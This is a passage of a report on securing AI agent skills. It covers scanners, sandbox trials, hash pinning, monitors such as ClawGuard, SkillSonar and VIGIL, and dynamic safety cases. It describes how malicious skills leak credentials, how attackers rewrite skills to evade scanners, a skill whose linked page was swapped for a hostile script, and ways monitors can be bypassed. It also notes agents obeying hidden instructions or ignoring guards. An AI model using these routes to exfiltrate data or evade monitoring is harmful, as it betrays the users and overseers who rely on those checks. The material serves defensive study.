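Some skills look harmless until an agent uses them in the right surroundings. Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, give the example of a skill that organises files and has a rule for sending certain types of file for "review". The rule looks like ordinary file management, but it becomes a leak if the folder contains a file of login details. Their method works as follows:

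1. A language model reads the skill and lists the tools it might use and the sensitive things those tools could reach.
2. It writes ordinary-looking tasks that should exercise the risky parts, and specifies the files, fake credentials or saved memories that each task needs.
3. An agent attempts the tasks in a sandbox with only that skill enabled. If a run fails for a technical reason, another model tries to fix the set-up and repeats it.
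4. A judge model reads the record and decides whether the agent did only harmless work, carried out a harmful step or refused one. It can also return "uncertain".

A skill counts as malicious even if the agent refuses the harmful step. This is sensible because a different model might not refuse, but it means some detections come from the agent reading a skill's files rather than from the skill's behaviour. In the paper's main example, the agent opened a helper script, saw that it would send login details to an outside server and refused to run it. A good reviewer in the second stage could have found this too.

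*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds checks on whether the skill caused the suspicious action and whether the advertised task required it. The method first lists what the task needs, such as reading one document and saving a new copy. A model then searches the skill's files for anything that might go beyond those needs and turns each suspicion into a test.

Each test uses two copies of a simulated environment. One holds only what the task needs, and the other also holds a decoy, such as a fake password file, that a legitimate skill would have no reason to touch. The agent does the task in each environment with and without the skill, for four runs in total. The same paired design is used to measure uplift, but here it is used to detect harm. The system ignores anything the agent also does without the skill, and it reports a violation only if a harmful action was completed and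 the task didn't call for it. If a test never reaches the suspicious code, the system marks the result "unresolved" rather than "safe".

One skill tested in *SkillSentry* was presented as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. A scanner that relied on a language model accepted this and passed the skill. *SkillSentry* put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared when the skill was on and stayed when it was off.

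The trial runs worked only because a model had first read the skill and worked out what to test. Without that guidance, they found 8% of the harmful skills in one benchmark and 4% in another. Reading alone found 80% and 84%. Leaving out the runs without the skill raised the average false-positive rate from 3.2% to 10%. (Most of the percentages in these comparisons are multiples of two or four, which suggests small samples.)

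The method is also slow and uses many tokens. On a sample of 200 skills, it took two minutes and about 188,000 input tokens per skill, compared with about two seconds and no tokens for the fastest scanner. Checking a million public skills would take about 188 billion input tokens, and a registry would have to recheck skills whenever they changed. A company that vets 50 skills a year could easily run it.

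### How scanners performed in tests

The table gives results for a selection of scanners. Lan and Xiao tested theirs on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. Li, Ying and colleagues used existing benchmarks, including SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench. The last column is calculated with the formula above, on the assumption that each scanner would have the same error rates in a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

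| Scanner | Test set | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that would be right in a registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScanner, fixed rules | Lan and Xiao | 70% | 12% | 0.9% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | Lan and Xiao | 98% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | Lan and Xiao | 88% | 8% | 1.7% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | SkillTrustBench | 97% | 54% | 0.3% |
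| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | SkillTrustBench | 98% | 49% | 0.3% |
| SkillSentry | SkillTrustBench | 96% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | MalSkillBench | 99% | 4% | 3.9% |
| SkillSentry | MalSkillBench | 95% | 2% | 6.1% |

The 5% false-positive rate used in the earlier calculation is therefore lower than the rates of most of these scanners. Trial runs did clearly better than most alternatives, but in a registry more than nine in ten of their flags would still be false alarms. The rates are also uncertain. Runtime Skill Audit's 8% comes from four false alarms among 50 skills, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%.

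Results for the same scanner vary widely between benchmarks, so a vendor's detection rate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which skills the vendor tested. Skill Vetter, which instructs a language model to inspect the whole skill, flagged half of the harmless skills in SkillTrustBench but only 4% in MalSkillBench. It also scored slightly higher than *SkillSentry* on F1 in MalSkillBench and took less than a quarter of the time. Cisco's scanner, when used with a language model, found 97% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench but only 5% in a third benchmark, HarmfulSkillBench, where *SkillSentry* found 99.5%.

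Different scanners also flag different skills. In the first stage of their survey, Liu, Wang and colleagues used a program with fixed rules and a set of language-based detectors. Together they flagged 12,847 skills, but only 128 of these (1%) were flagged by both. If each had flagged as many skills as it did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 480. The researchers conclude that the two are complementary, which is reasonable, since one looks mainly for risky code and the other for manipulative or disguised text. But the difference also makes a clean result from one a poor reason to dismiss a warning from the other.

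Attackers can run public scanners too, and revise a skill until it passes. Lan and Xiao simulated this with 20 malicious skills. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of each skill with the same harmful purpose, and the researchers kept the one that best evaded the static scanners. SkillScanner found all 20 skills at first and none after one round. Another scanner, Aguara, found none after two. Runtime Skill Audit still found 19 or 20 in every round, but the researchers did not choose versions for their ability to evade it. A fair test would let the attacker practise against the sandbox as well, for example by writing skills that wait for weeks or stay harmless when the files look fake.

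*SkillSentry* also found between 76% and 100% of harmful skills when tested against four published ways of disguising them, although its false-positive rate rose to 18% in one of the tests.

### Flaws that don't cause harm in use

Scanners also report accidental security flaws, many of which turn out not to matter. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, screened all 48,682 skills in the ClawHub registry for such flaws and reviewed 3,428 cases by hand. The screen was right 95% of the time about installation instructions that download and immediately run a program, but only 5% of the time about skills that print passwords or keys.

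Nearly half (49.6%) of the skills whose dependencies the researchers could identify relied on software with a publicly known flaw. But an agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of those skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were more dangerous. The researchers exploited 21 of the 22 they tried in a sandbox. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look at a skill's own scripts first.

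Vetting a skill can't remove every danger that arises when an agent uses it. The researchers ran a live agent with 200 flagged skills and planted hostile instructions in the material it processed. The agent ran the attacker's code with 48.5% of the skills, but the code reached a flaw in the skill with only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases, the agent's own command shell ran the code before the skill had started, so the fix belongs in the harness.

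In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues studied contradictions within skills, such as instructions that describe a feature the script doesn't have. They confirmed 1,182 contradictions in 575 skills, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one. They then built 49 tasks, each around one real contradiction, and compared runs using the original skill with runs using a corrected version.

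| Model | Average gain in task score from the correction | Runs in which the model followed the contradiction into failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.136 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.085 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.023 | 12% |

All three models read the skill in at least 93% of runs, so the difference came mostly from what they did after reading it. DeepSeek recovered in 56% of the runs where it encountered a contradiction. The researchers conclude that the number of contradictions in a skill is a poor measure of its risk in use. Their tasks may overstate the danger, because they designed each one to trigger a contradiction that an ordinary task might never trigger.

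These were quality defects, not attacks, so the result doesn't justify ignoring a warning about stolen passwords. It does mean that a trial with one model is weak evidence of how a skill will work with another. If the IT staff test the invoice skill with a strong model and later switch to a cheaper one, they should repeat the trial.

### Why an approval expires

A skill can pass every check and become dangerous later without any change to its files. In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a skill for designing web pages. The skill linked to an outside website, which AIR controlled, and directed the agent to follow the set-up instructions there. At first the link led to genuine documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. According to The Hacker News (2026),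 the script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but an attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that figure, and AIR was launching a product that addresses the problem. The method is easier to verify. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the developer Hoppe (2026) traces AIR's original report, *The Story of Skills*, and the skill's public history on GitHub, where Hoppe found the instruction file still available in September. The file's text would suit an honest skill for the same job except for the website address, which a reviewer could recognize as wrong only by knowing the real one.

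This can happen without a planned attack. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that web addresses used as examples in 349 skills had begun sending some visitors to scam sites. The skills' developers presumably meant no harm. Links can also go dead, and then anyone may be able to register the address. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that AIR found 925 live skills that depended on dead links, registered the addresses and took control of about 134,000 agents. These are again AIR's own figures, published here by one of its investors.

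A skill's own code can change after it has been checked. In the campaign TechRadar reported, attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. A registry that scans only new skills would miss the added code. According to AppSec Adventures, the marketplace Orca examined scanned each skill when its author created it and again only once it had become popular, so an author could alter it in between. Installing a skill there also silently replaced any existing skill with the same name.

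### Tying approval to a fixed version

The usual protection against altered files is to pin a version. When someone approves a module, a program calculates a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the module's files. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so the harness can recalculate it before loading the module and refuse the module if the hashes differ. Unlike scanning, this check doesn't require judging what looks malicious.

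Pinning works only if the harness checks that the files it receives match the approved version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) describes a flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four let marketplaces pin plugins, which are packages that can include skills and tools. The agents requested the approved version but never verified that the files they received matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). Anyone who controlled a plugin's source could therefore deliver different code, and with automatic updates on, the user didn't have to click anything.

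The fault was in the agents, so no marketplace could fix it. As of 21 September, new versions of Claude Code and Codex had closed the gap, GitHub Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI had been discontinued and would not get one (Sakis, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). A company that reviewed plugins carefully and pinned their versions could still have run code that nobody had reviewed. Its staff could have found the problem by approving a harmless plugin, altering it at the source and checking whether the agent still loaded it.

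A small company can also do the comparison itself. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, describe a script that hashes 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages every day and lists any files that have changed. It gave the right result in all ten of their planted tests, including an edit that kept the file's size and faked its date. They wait 14 days before reapproving a changed module, unless someone gives a written reason not to wait. The delay gives other people time to discover a bad update, but it also holds back security fixes. Because the script runs only once a day, an agent may load an altered skill hours before the next scan.

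A digital signature proves who published a module, so it can expose an impostor, but a trusted author can still sign a harmful update. In August 2026, the software-security foundation OWASP published the first version of the Agentic Skills Top 10, a list of risks that comes with working code for signing, sandboxing and pinning, according to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*.

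None of these measures covers content outside the files. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. If the invoice skill reads its matching rules from a website, its hash stays the same when the website changes. The IT staff could save a copy of the rules in the skill's folder, so that the hash covers them, and set the sandbox to block the website. For a tool on another company's server, they can hash the description but not the program behind it. Some content, such as exchange rates or a supplier's price list, has to be current. The staff can approve its source and limit what the agent may do with it, but they can't approve the content in advance.

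## Monitoring an agent whose normal behaviour changes

The agent receives exchange rates and price lists only after vetting, so someone has to watch what it does with them. An automated monitor can flag actions that the agent has rarely taken before, but each new module, even a harmless one, changes the agent's normal behaviour.

### The baseline problem

Suppose the office assistant handles 1,000 tasks a day and has only the file reader for its first month. A monitor flags any kind of action that appeared in fewer than 1% of that month's tasks. The company then installs the sender, and employees use it to place 50 supplier orders a day. The assistant also sends payroll data to an outside address three times in the following month.

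The monitor has no record of any network transfer, so it flags all 1,503. Only 0.2% of the flags are correct, and staff need 50 hours to check them all at two minutes each. Retraining the monitor on the latest month would stop the false alarms, but the monitor would also miss the next payroll leak, because transfers now appear in 5% of tasks, which is above the threshold at which it stops flagging them.

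Narrower categories would help. If the monitor counted transfers to suppliers separately from other transfers, the three leaks would still be rare. But they wouldn't help with harm that happens regularly. If a tampered ordering skill sent a copy of every order to a second address, the month's records would contain 1,500 copies, and a retrained monitor would treat copying and ordering as equally normal.

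People who maintain skills face a similar trade-off. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) points out that a program that reports every changed address, version or setting around a skill raises false alarms, while one that filters heavily misses changes that break the skill. The paper proposes checking only the assumptions the skill depends on. In a study of 49 real skills, 86% of the problems this method reported were genuine, by a conservative count.

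### Judging an action by the loaded set

Let x be the task, L the loaded set and a an action. A monitor that ignores modules flags an action when P(a | x) is below some threshold ε. That probability is an average over all the sets the agent might have loaded:

P(a | x) = Σ_L P(L | x) · P(a | x, L)

The probability of an action given the task alone, P(a | x), changes whenever people start loading different modules, even if the agent behaves the same way with each set. A monitor can correct for this by flagging an action when P(a | x, L), its probability given both the task x and the loaded set L, is below a threshold ε.

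Suppose the assistant makes a transfer in 90% of the order tasks in which it has loaded the sender, and in none of the others. It loads the sender in 2% of order tasks during a pilot and in 60% after the full launch.

| Chance of a transfer in an order task | Pilot | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the loaded set | 0.018 | 0.54 |
| With the sender loaded | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the sender loaded | 0 | 0 |

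With a 5% threshold, a monitor that ignores the loaded set flags every legitimate order in the pilot. After the launch, it would pass a transfer by an assistant that hadn't loaded the sender, even though such a transfer would mean there was an unknown route out of the company. A monitor that uses the loaded set gets both cases right in both periods.

The remedy has a serious weakness, which is that it can excuse harm caused by the module itself. If the tampered skill copies every order, the chance of copying given that skill is close to 1. The company can reduce this risk by taking the expected behaviour from trial runs of the approved version and not from whatever the module has done since. It can also monitor P(L | x), the chance of loading that set for that task. A request to summarise the payroll rarely needs the sender, so loading it is worth a flag before any data moves. (A lasting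 change in which sets people load may also be a reason to review the safety case.)

The method also fails for modules that are new to the monitor. By the 3/n rule from the section on base-model tests, it takes about 300 uses without an action to show that the action occurs less than 1% of the time. A library of 200 modules has 19,900 pairs, and a task that loads five modules covers ten of them. Even if every pair were used equally often, 300 uses of each would take 597,000 tasks, or about 20 months at 1,000 tasks a day. Updating a module would restart the count for its pairs. Until there is enough data, the company could use a baseline from similar modules and give the new one tighter permissions.

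### What the log has to record

To judge actions this way, the monitor needs the record described earlier of loaded modules, opened files and tool calls. For each action, the log should also show:

- a hash of each loaded module's files
- when each module entered the context, since a module can't explain an action that came before it
- which of the modules' scripts the agent ran
- the task, and who or what approved the action

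Commercial products record part of this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can attach the name of the skill, plugin or MCP server to each model request, list the enabled plugins at the start of a session, and record whether a person, a hook or a setting decided each tool call. But by default the log replaces the names of third-party plugins with "third-party". When a plugin is installed, the log includes its version only if the marketplace gives one and, for third-party marketplaces, only if detailed logging is on. The log also contains a hash for some plugins, but Claude Code computes it from the plugin's name and marketplace, so it stays the same when the plugin's files change. A setting in a project folder can also switch off an entire category of logs unless an administrator has locked it.

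Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the logs for Cowork, a product closer to the office assistant. One identifier links everything the agent did in response to a single prompt, which helps in reconstructing a task. File paths and other arguments appear only if an administrator turns them on, and the reference lists no field for a module's version. Anthropic also says skills from other developers appear under a placeholder name unless the log captures tool details. The default log therefore omits the names of the modules that probably need the most attention. Turning on these details, however, copies sensitive material into another system.

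Records of a script's file and network activity have to come from the sandbox or the operating system, because a log of tool calls may not include that activity.

### ClawGuard: rules taken from the task

A monitor can avoid the baseline problem by taking its rules from the task and not from past behaviour. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, built a system of this kind for the OpenClaw harness:

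1. Before the first tool call, the model proposes rules for which commands, files and network addresses the task needs, using only the user's request. The user can edit them.
2. The company adds fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. These override the task's rules.
3. When the agent first uses a skill, a language model reads the skill and accepts or rejects it. That verdict stands until the skill's content changes.
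4. Before each call, the software removes secrets such as access keys and compares the command, file path and address with the rules. It blocks anything forbidden and asks the user about anything the rules don't cover.

A rule that forbids an ordering skill from opening the payroll file will block the call no matter how often the skill has made it before.

In tests of five models on 84 attacks hidden in skill files, the system cut the average attack success rate from 34% to 8%. The rate fell from 61% to 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve, with a rate of 1% without the system and 0% with it.

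The attacks that still worked mostly involved no suspicious tool call. One skill gave high scores to websites about sustainable energy without reviewing them, and another deleted paragraphs containing certain words while editing a document. An invoice skill that approved one supplier's overcharges would get past the rules in the same way. (The paper describes six such failures as common to all five models, but its results show five successful attacks on GPT-5.4 and none on Sonnet 4.6.)

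In the attack tests, the researchers refused every request for approval. Under the same policy, agents kept 87% of their usual success on harmless web, operating-system and coding tasks. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95%, but the researchers didn't measure how many attacks would succeed if users approved some requests. Success fell most on web tasks, probably because they often lead to addresses that nobody foresaw. A skill loaded halfway through a task could cause the same difficulty, because the rules were set before it was loaded.

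ClawGuard also relies on the agent's own model to write the task rules and inspect skills. In tests on suspicious skills from a public registry, the weakest model still let through about a third of the attacks in three categories, including data theft.

### SkillSonar: a guard that is itself a skill

*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the guard inside a skill called SkillSonar. Its instructions tell the agent to sort each proposed action into one of four levels. The agent carries out routine actions, narrows slightly risky ones, justifies riskier ones and sometimes asks the user to confirm them, and blocks or replaces those clearly outside the task. Staff can read and edit the guard, and it works without changes to the harness.

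The researchers improved the text by running versions of it against a training set of 95 attacks and having a model revise it where it failed. They then tested it on 52 other attacks of the same kinds and 59 of two kinds left out of the training. These are the averages over ten runs with the model GLM-5 in Claude Code:

| Protection | Successful attacks, familiar kinds | Successful attacks, new kinds | Task score, familiar kinds | Task score, new kinds |
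|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.6% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SkillSonar | 10.4% | 11.5% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| The harness's permission prompts | 12.2% | 7.3% | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| The same prompts, with seven common commands exempt | 46.0% | 61.0% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

On familiar attacks, SkillSonar balanced stopping attacks and completing tasks better than the harness's own prompts did. On new kinds of attack, the prompts stopped more at the same task score. But exempting a few everyday commands from the prompts, such as those that run Python programs, removed almost all of their protection.

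A guard of this kind works only if the agent consults it, and a safety skill rarely matches the topic of a request. Yang and colleagues therefore added an instruction to every prompt to call SkillSonar before doing anything else. Without that instruction, familiar kinds of attack succeeded 40.0% of the time and new kinds 58.2%, so installing the guard was nearly useless unless the agent called it. The instruction is only text, like the text-only checkpoints described earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that the agent may ignore or misapply the guard.

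Attackers can also adapt to the guard. When the researchers let an attacking agent revise its skills over three rounds against the finished guard, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 45.1% without a guard. For skills that misrepresent what they do, the guard lowered the rate only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The guard was also less effective in OpenClaw, where roughly a quarter of attacks succeeded with it in place.

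### SkillSentry: checking a skill's own procedure

*SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate model of expected behaviour for each skill, which is close to estimating P(a | x, L). It is meant to make agents more reliable and bears on safety only incidentally. The sandbox tester by Li and colleagues, described in the last section, is a different system with the same name.

A language model first extracts the steps and their order from the skill's instructions, then adds commands that appeared in successful and failed runs. During a task, the system checks each proposed action through a hook (a point at which the harness passes the action to an outside program). If the agent skips a step, the system blocks the action and reports what is missing. If the action resembles one from a failed run, the system blocks it once but allows it if the agent tries again. Actions that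 match no pattern go ahead, and if the checker crashes, all actions do. The agent can't finish until it has completed the required steps.

The average success rate rose from 62.6% to 77.7% across 15 skills and four combinations of model and harness. The researchers kept only skills whose original task every combination had solved at least once in five attempts, so the gain applies to agents that could already do the work. What the system learned with one model kept 94% of its effectiveness with another model in the same harness, so a baseline for each skill may remain partly useful after a company changes its base model.

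Most of these design choices would be wrong for a safety monitor. An attack that matches no known pattern passes, and one that is blocked the first time can pass on the second attempt. The system also learns from runs that completed the task, even if they also did something harmful. If a tampered invoice skill matched the invoices correctly but also copied them to an outside address, the system could learn the copying as part of a successful run. If the skill's instructions made copying a required step, the system would stop the agent from finishing without it.

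The system also gives little help with tasks that switch repeatedly between steps of different skills, where dangerous combinations can arise. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor outside the agent that checks each proposed call against the whole record of the task. In the paper's main example, an agent estimates a car camera's motion, then uses the estimate to pick out moving objects without first running the required check on it. Each call is valid on its own, but the sequence breaks a rule. For the office assistant, the rule might be that nothing from the payroll file may be sent out unless a manager has already approved it.

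VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations in a test of 152 runs, and 89.6% of its flags were correct. It monitors only tool calls, so it would miss a script that read the payroll and sent it out without making separate tool calls.

### Limits that do not depend on what a module says

Fixed permissions, such as the deny rules described earlier, don't depend on a judgement about each action as these monitors do. Their effectiveness depends on who sets them. *SkillGuard* (2026) enforces a list of permissions that comes with each skill. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox that guarantees a skill can't reach anything outside its declared list. Such a list helps when an attacker hijacks a legitimate skill, but a malicious author can declare everything the attack needs. *SkillScope* (2026) adds the requirement that each action be allowed and necessary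 for the current task. The company can also set its own limits and ignore what the skill declares.

**Isolation.** Jiang and colleagues distinguish sandboxes for each skill, for each session and for each level of trust. In the office assistant, a separate sandbox for the sender skill would stop its scripts from opening the shared drive. It wouldn't stop the model from reading the payroll with one skill and passing the figures to the sender skill, because both skills' text and results share one context. To separate the skills fully, the company would have to run them in different sessions and control what passes between them.

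A network allowlist names the only addresses an agent may contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that it has to be combined with limits on file access, because an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, not MCP servers or the built-in file tools. To restrict those too, a company would have to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

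The office assistant's list could contain just the ordering sites of three suppliers. Payroll data could still leave in the comment field of an order, but only to one of those suppliers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs partly because of similar failures along permitted routes.

**Approval for irreversible actions.** The company can't recall data once it has been sent outside, so it is worth delaying a transfer until a manager approves it. But a manager asked to approve all 1,500 orders a month might soon stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The harness could instead hold a transfer for approval only if the assistant has opened the payroll file in the same task. Suppose 30 of the month's orders meet that condition, along with the three leaks. The manager then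 sees 33 requests instead of 1,503, and one in 11 is a leak.

This rule needs no baseline, and installing another skill doesn't change it. It would miss a leak spread over two tasks, for example if the assistant saved payroll figures in a note and sent the note the next day. It would also miss leaks of contracts and customer lists unless the company added those files to the rule.

### How the approaches compare

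| Approach | Missed harm | False alarms | Cost and delay | Dependence on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGuard | 8% of attacks in skill files | 13% of normal success lost with no approvals, 5% with up to three | 5% more tokens, plus waits for approval | The model writes the rules, but software enforces them |
| SkillSonar | 10–12% of attacks with GLM-5; 23% after attackers adapted | No loss on harmless tasks with GLM-5, 9% with GPT-5.4 | From 35% fewer tokens to 75% more, depending on model and harness | The agent must consult the guard and obey it |
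| SkillSentry (runtime assurance) | Not measured | Not measured separately | 9% more tokens | Software checks each action, but the agent can repeat some refused actions |
| Fixed permissions | Anything that uses a permitted route | Any legitimate action outside the limits | Mainly waits for approval | None, if enforced outside the agent |

The first two rows don't show which system is safer, because their tests used different attacks and models. For most companies, fixed permissions are the best place to start, since they still apply when the agent is confused or compromised. ClawGuard's rules can then narrow access for each task. SkillSonar is a reasonable addition where staff can't change the harness, but it is a poor substitute for enforced limits.

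The false-alarm figures for ClawGuard and SkillSonar also don't show how many alarms a legitimate new skill would cause. ClawGuard's harmless tasks came from standard web, operating-system and coding benchmarks, and SkillSonar's had no task skill loaded. A company could find out by comparing the alarms raised on harmless tasks before and after it installs a skill that is new to its monitor. It could then add a tampered version of the skill in a sandbox, retrain the monitor on the resulting records as it normally would, and check whether the monitor still flags the harm.

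## Safety cases that allow for new modules

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that most research on monitoring AI agents describes a local safeguard without connecting it to the requirement it serves. A safety case can make that connection, but according to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional safety cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. An agent's tools and prompts may change, AI tools may produce some of the evidence, and this may happen too fast for anyone to update the safety case by hand.

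### The assumption that a new module breaks

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument: the model is safe because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one for cyberattacks. It works down from a broad claim to one that a test can support:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
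2. In particular, it can't help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. A model that could give that much help would score above a certain threshold on capture-the-flag tasks, and this model can't.
4. In tests, the model scored below the threshold.

Each step depends on assumptions, which Goemans and colleagues call side-claims. The third step assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the threshold matches what an apprentice can do. The fourth supports the third only if the testers brought out the model's best performance. The template also lists defeaters, which are known ways the argument could fail.

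A new module can make the assumption about elicitation false. In the hacking example from the section on base-model tests, adding a scanner and a database together raised the score from 20% to 62%, past the 50% threshold. The 20% result is still correct for the base model, but it no longer supports the third step.

Goemans and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They want testers to keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains diminish, and to watch leaderboards and developer forums for new techniques. They also recommend conservative thresholds as a safety margin, because some people will keep their improvements secret. If monitoring uncovers new risks, the developer follows one protocol to revise the case and another to take the model offline in an emergency. Their template attaches these protocols to its claim about novel attacks, but a skill that helps with ordinary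 attacks should trigger them too. The emergency protocol does little for a model with public weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

Claude models have since broken into real systems during tests, so a developer could hardly make this argument about the strongest current models. The argument can still work for weaker models and other dangers.

### Linking claims to measurements

In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case for frontier AI, which developers would revise as the system changes. They demonstrated it on a safety case template about cyber capabilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dynamic safety case links claims to live measurements through "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators. Lee and colleagues describe the revision as "semi-automated",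 so people still do some of the work.

Lee and colleagues suggest their own safety case pattern for a system that keeps changing. The developer claims that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update, and supports this by following a change procedure, comparing the new version with the old one on safety benchmarks, checking that the indicators stay within limits set in advance, and keeping a record of approvals. The comparison is the weak point for modules, because if no benchmark task causes the agent to load the new skill, both versions will score the same whatever the skill does.

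UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, already includes safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. An indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and a breach means a particular claim in the safety case is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, and leading indicators count warning signs, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. For the office assistant, a lagging indicator could be the number of customer records found outside the company, and a leading indicator could be the number of blocked attempts to reach an outside address.

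After a breach, a carmaker might update the software, reduce the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. Similarly, the company could remove a skill, cut off network access or switch the assistant off.

UL 4600 also requires engineers to record which configuration each measurement came from, and to consider new indicators when they update the software. An agent's configuration includes the skills and tools it has loaded. Without a record of these, a dangerous skill could easily go unnoticed. If the assistant uses a skill in 1% of tasks and the skill triples the number of blocked attempts in those tasks, the overall number rises by only 2%.

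A claim can be false even when no indicator has breached its threshold, because an indicator detects only some of the ways a claim can fail. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to find gaps in what the indicators cover. One of these flags any loss that indicators lower in the argument did not warn of beforehand. This helps engineers choose better indicators, but only after a loss has occurred. New modules are likely to create gaps because engineers chose the existing indicators for older modules.

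Denney, Pai and Habli introduced dynamic safety cases in 2015 in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an aviation example. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a cycle in which engineers identify the uncertain parts of a case, monitor them, analyse the data and respond. Rules can automate some responses. One rule removes a branch of the argument when its assumption fails, and another gives an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim drops too low. A company could apply the first rule to modules by withdrawing every claim that depends on the module list as soon as the harness loads something that isn't on it.

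Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give a simple rule for updating a risk estimate. Suppose the original case allows for m warning events in N runs, a rate of p = m/N. The next k runs should then produce about kp events. If they produce a larger number, x, the new estimate is

p′ = (m + x) / (N + k)

For example, a safety case might allow for 5 blocked transfers in 1,000 tasks, or 0.5%. The next 2,000 tasks should produce about 10 blocked transfers. If they produce 25, the new combined estimate is 30/3,000, or 1%, and engineers have to check whether the overall risk is still acceptable.

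This rule treats all the runs as samples of the same system, which is wrong if a new module caused the increase. If the 15 extra blocked transfers all came from 100 tasks with a new skill, the rate in those tasks is at least 15%, not 1%. Rare harms are also slow to measure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses a target of at most one runway overrun per million taxi operations for a self-steering aircraft. An assistant that handles 1,000 tasks a day would take almost three years to complete a million, and its modules would probably change many times before then.

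Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with "practical drift", in which operators loosen a safeguard slightly to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and they take this as evidence that the system is as safe as before. A company could drift in the same way by granting network access to one useful skill after another.

### Contracts between modules

Dynamic safety cases show when an argument needs revising, but revising all of it for every new module would be slow. Safety engineers have therefore long divided large safety cases into modules of argument. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines this modular structure with dynamic updating for systems that reconfigure themselves in use.

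Engineers commonly divide a safety case using assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract is a pair (A, G), in which the component delivers the guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. They can then replace a component without redoing the rest of the argument if the new one guarantees at least as much and assumes no more. Because modules that are safe alone can be unsafe together, the contracts also have to cover what passes between components.

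*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this to an agent's tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid information about authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. *Soteria* (2026) attaches conditions to each tool's inputs and outputs and adds rules about the whole sequence of calls. One rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking it up.

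A skill's author can write a guarantee in ordinary language, but software can check it only if it concerns something the software can observe:

| Statement in a skill | What could check it |
|---|---|
| This skill connects only to the supplier's ordering site. | A sandbox that all its network traffic passes through |
| The agent looks up a reservation before cancelling it. | A program that reads the record of tool calls |
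| The agent never shares confidential information. | A program can find exact copies of known records, but may miss a paraphrase |
| The agent summarises contracts accurately. | A person or another model, either of which can be wrong |

Agents often fail to follow a skill's instructions, so something outside the model has to enforce even a checkable statement, as with the permission lists in the last section. *Dynamic Agent Skills* recommends a manifest that covers a skill's dependencies, network addresses and allowed tools as well as its permissions. A person or a model still has to translate the prose into that manifest, and a mistake in translation would produce a rule that the harness enforces but that doesn't protect what the company cares about.

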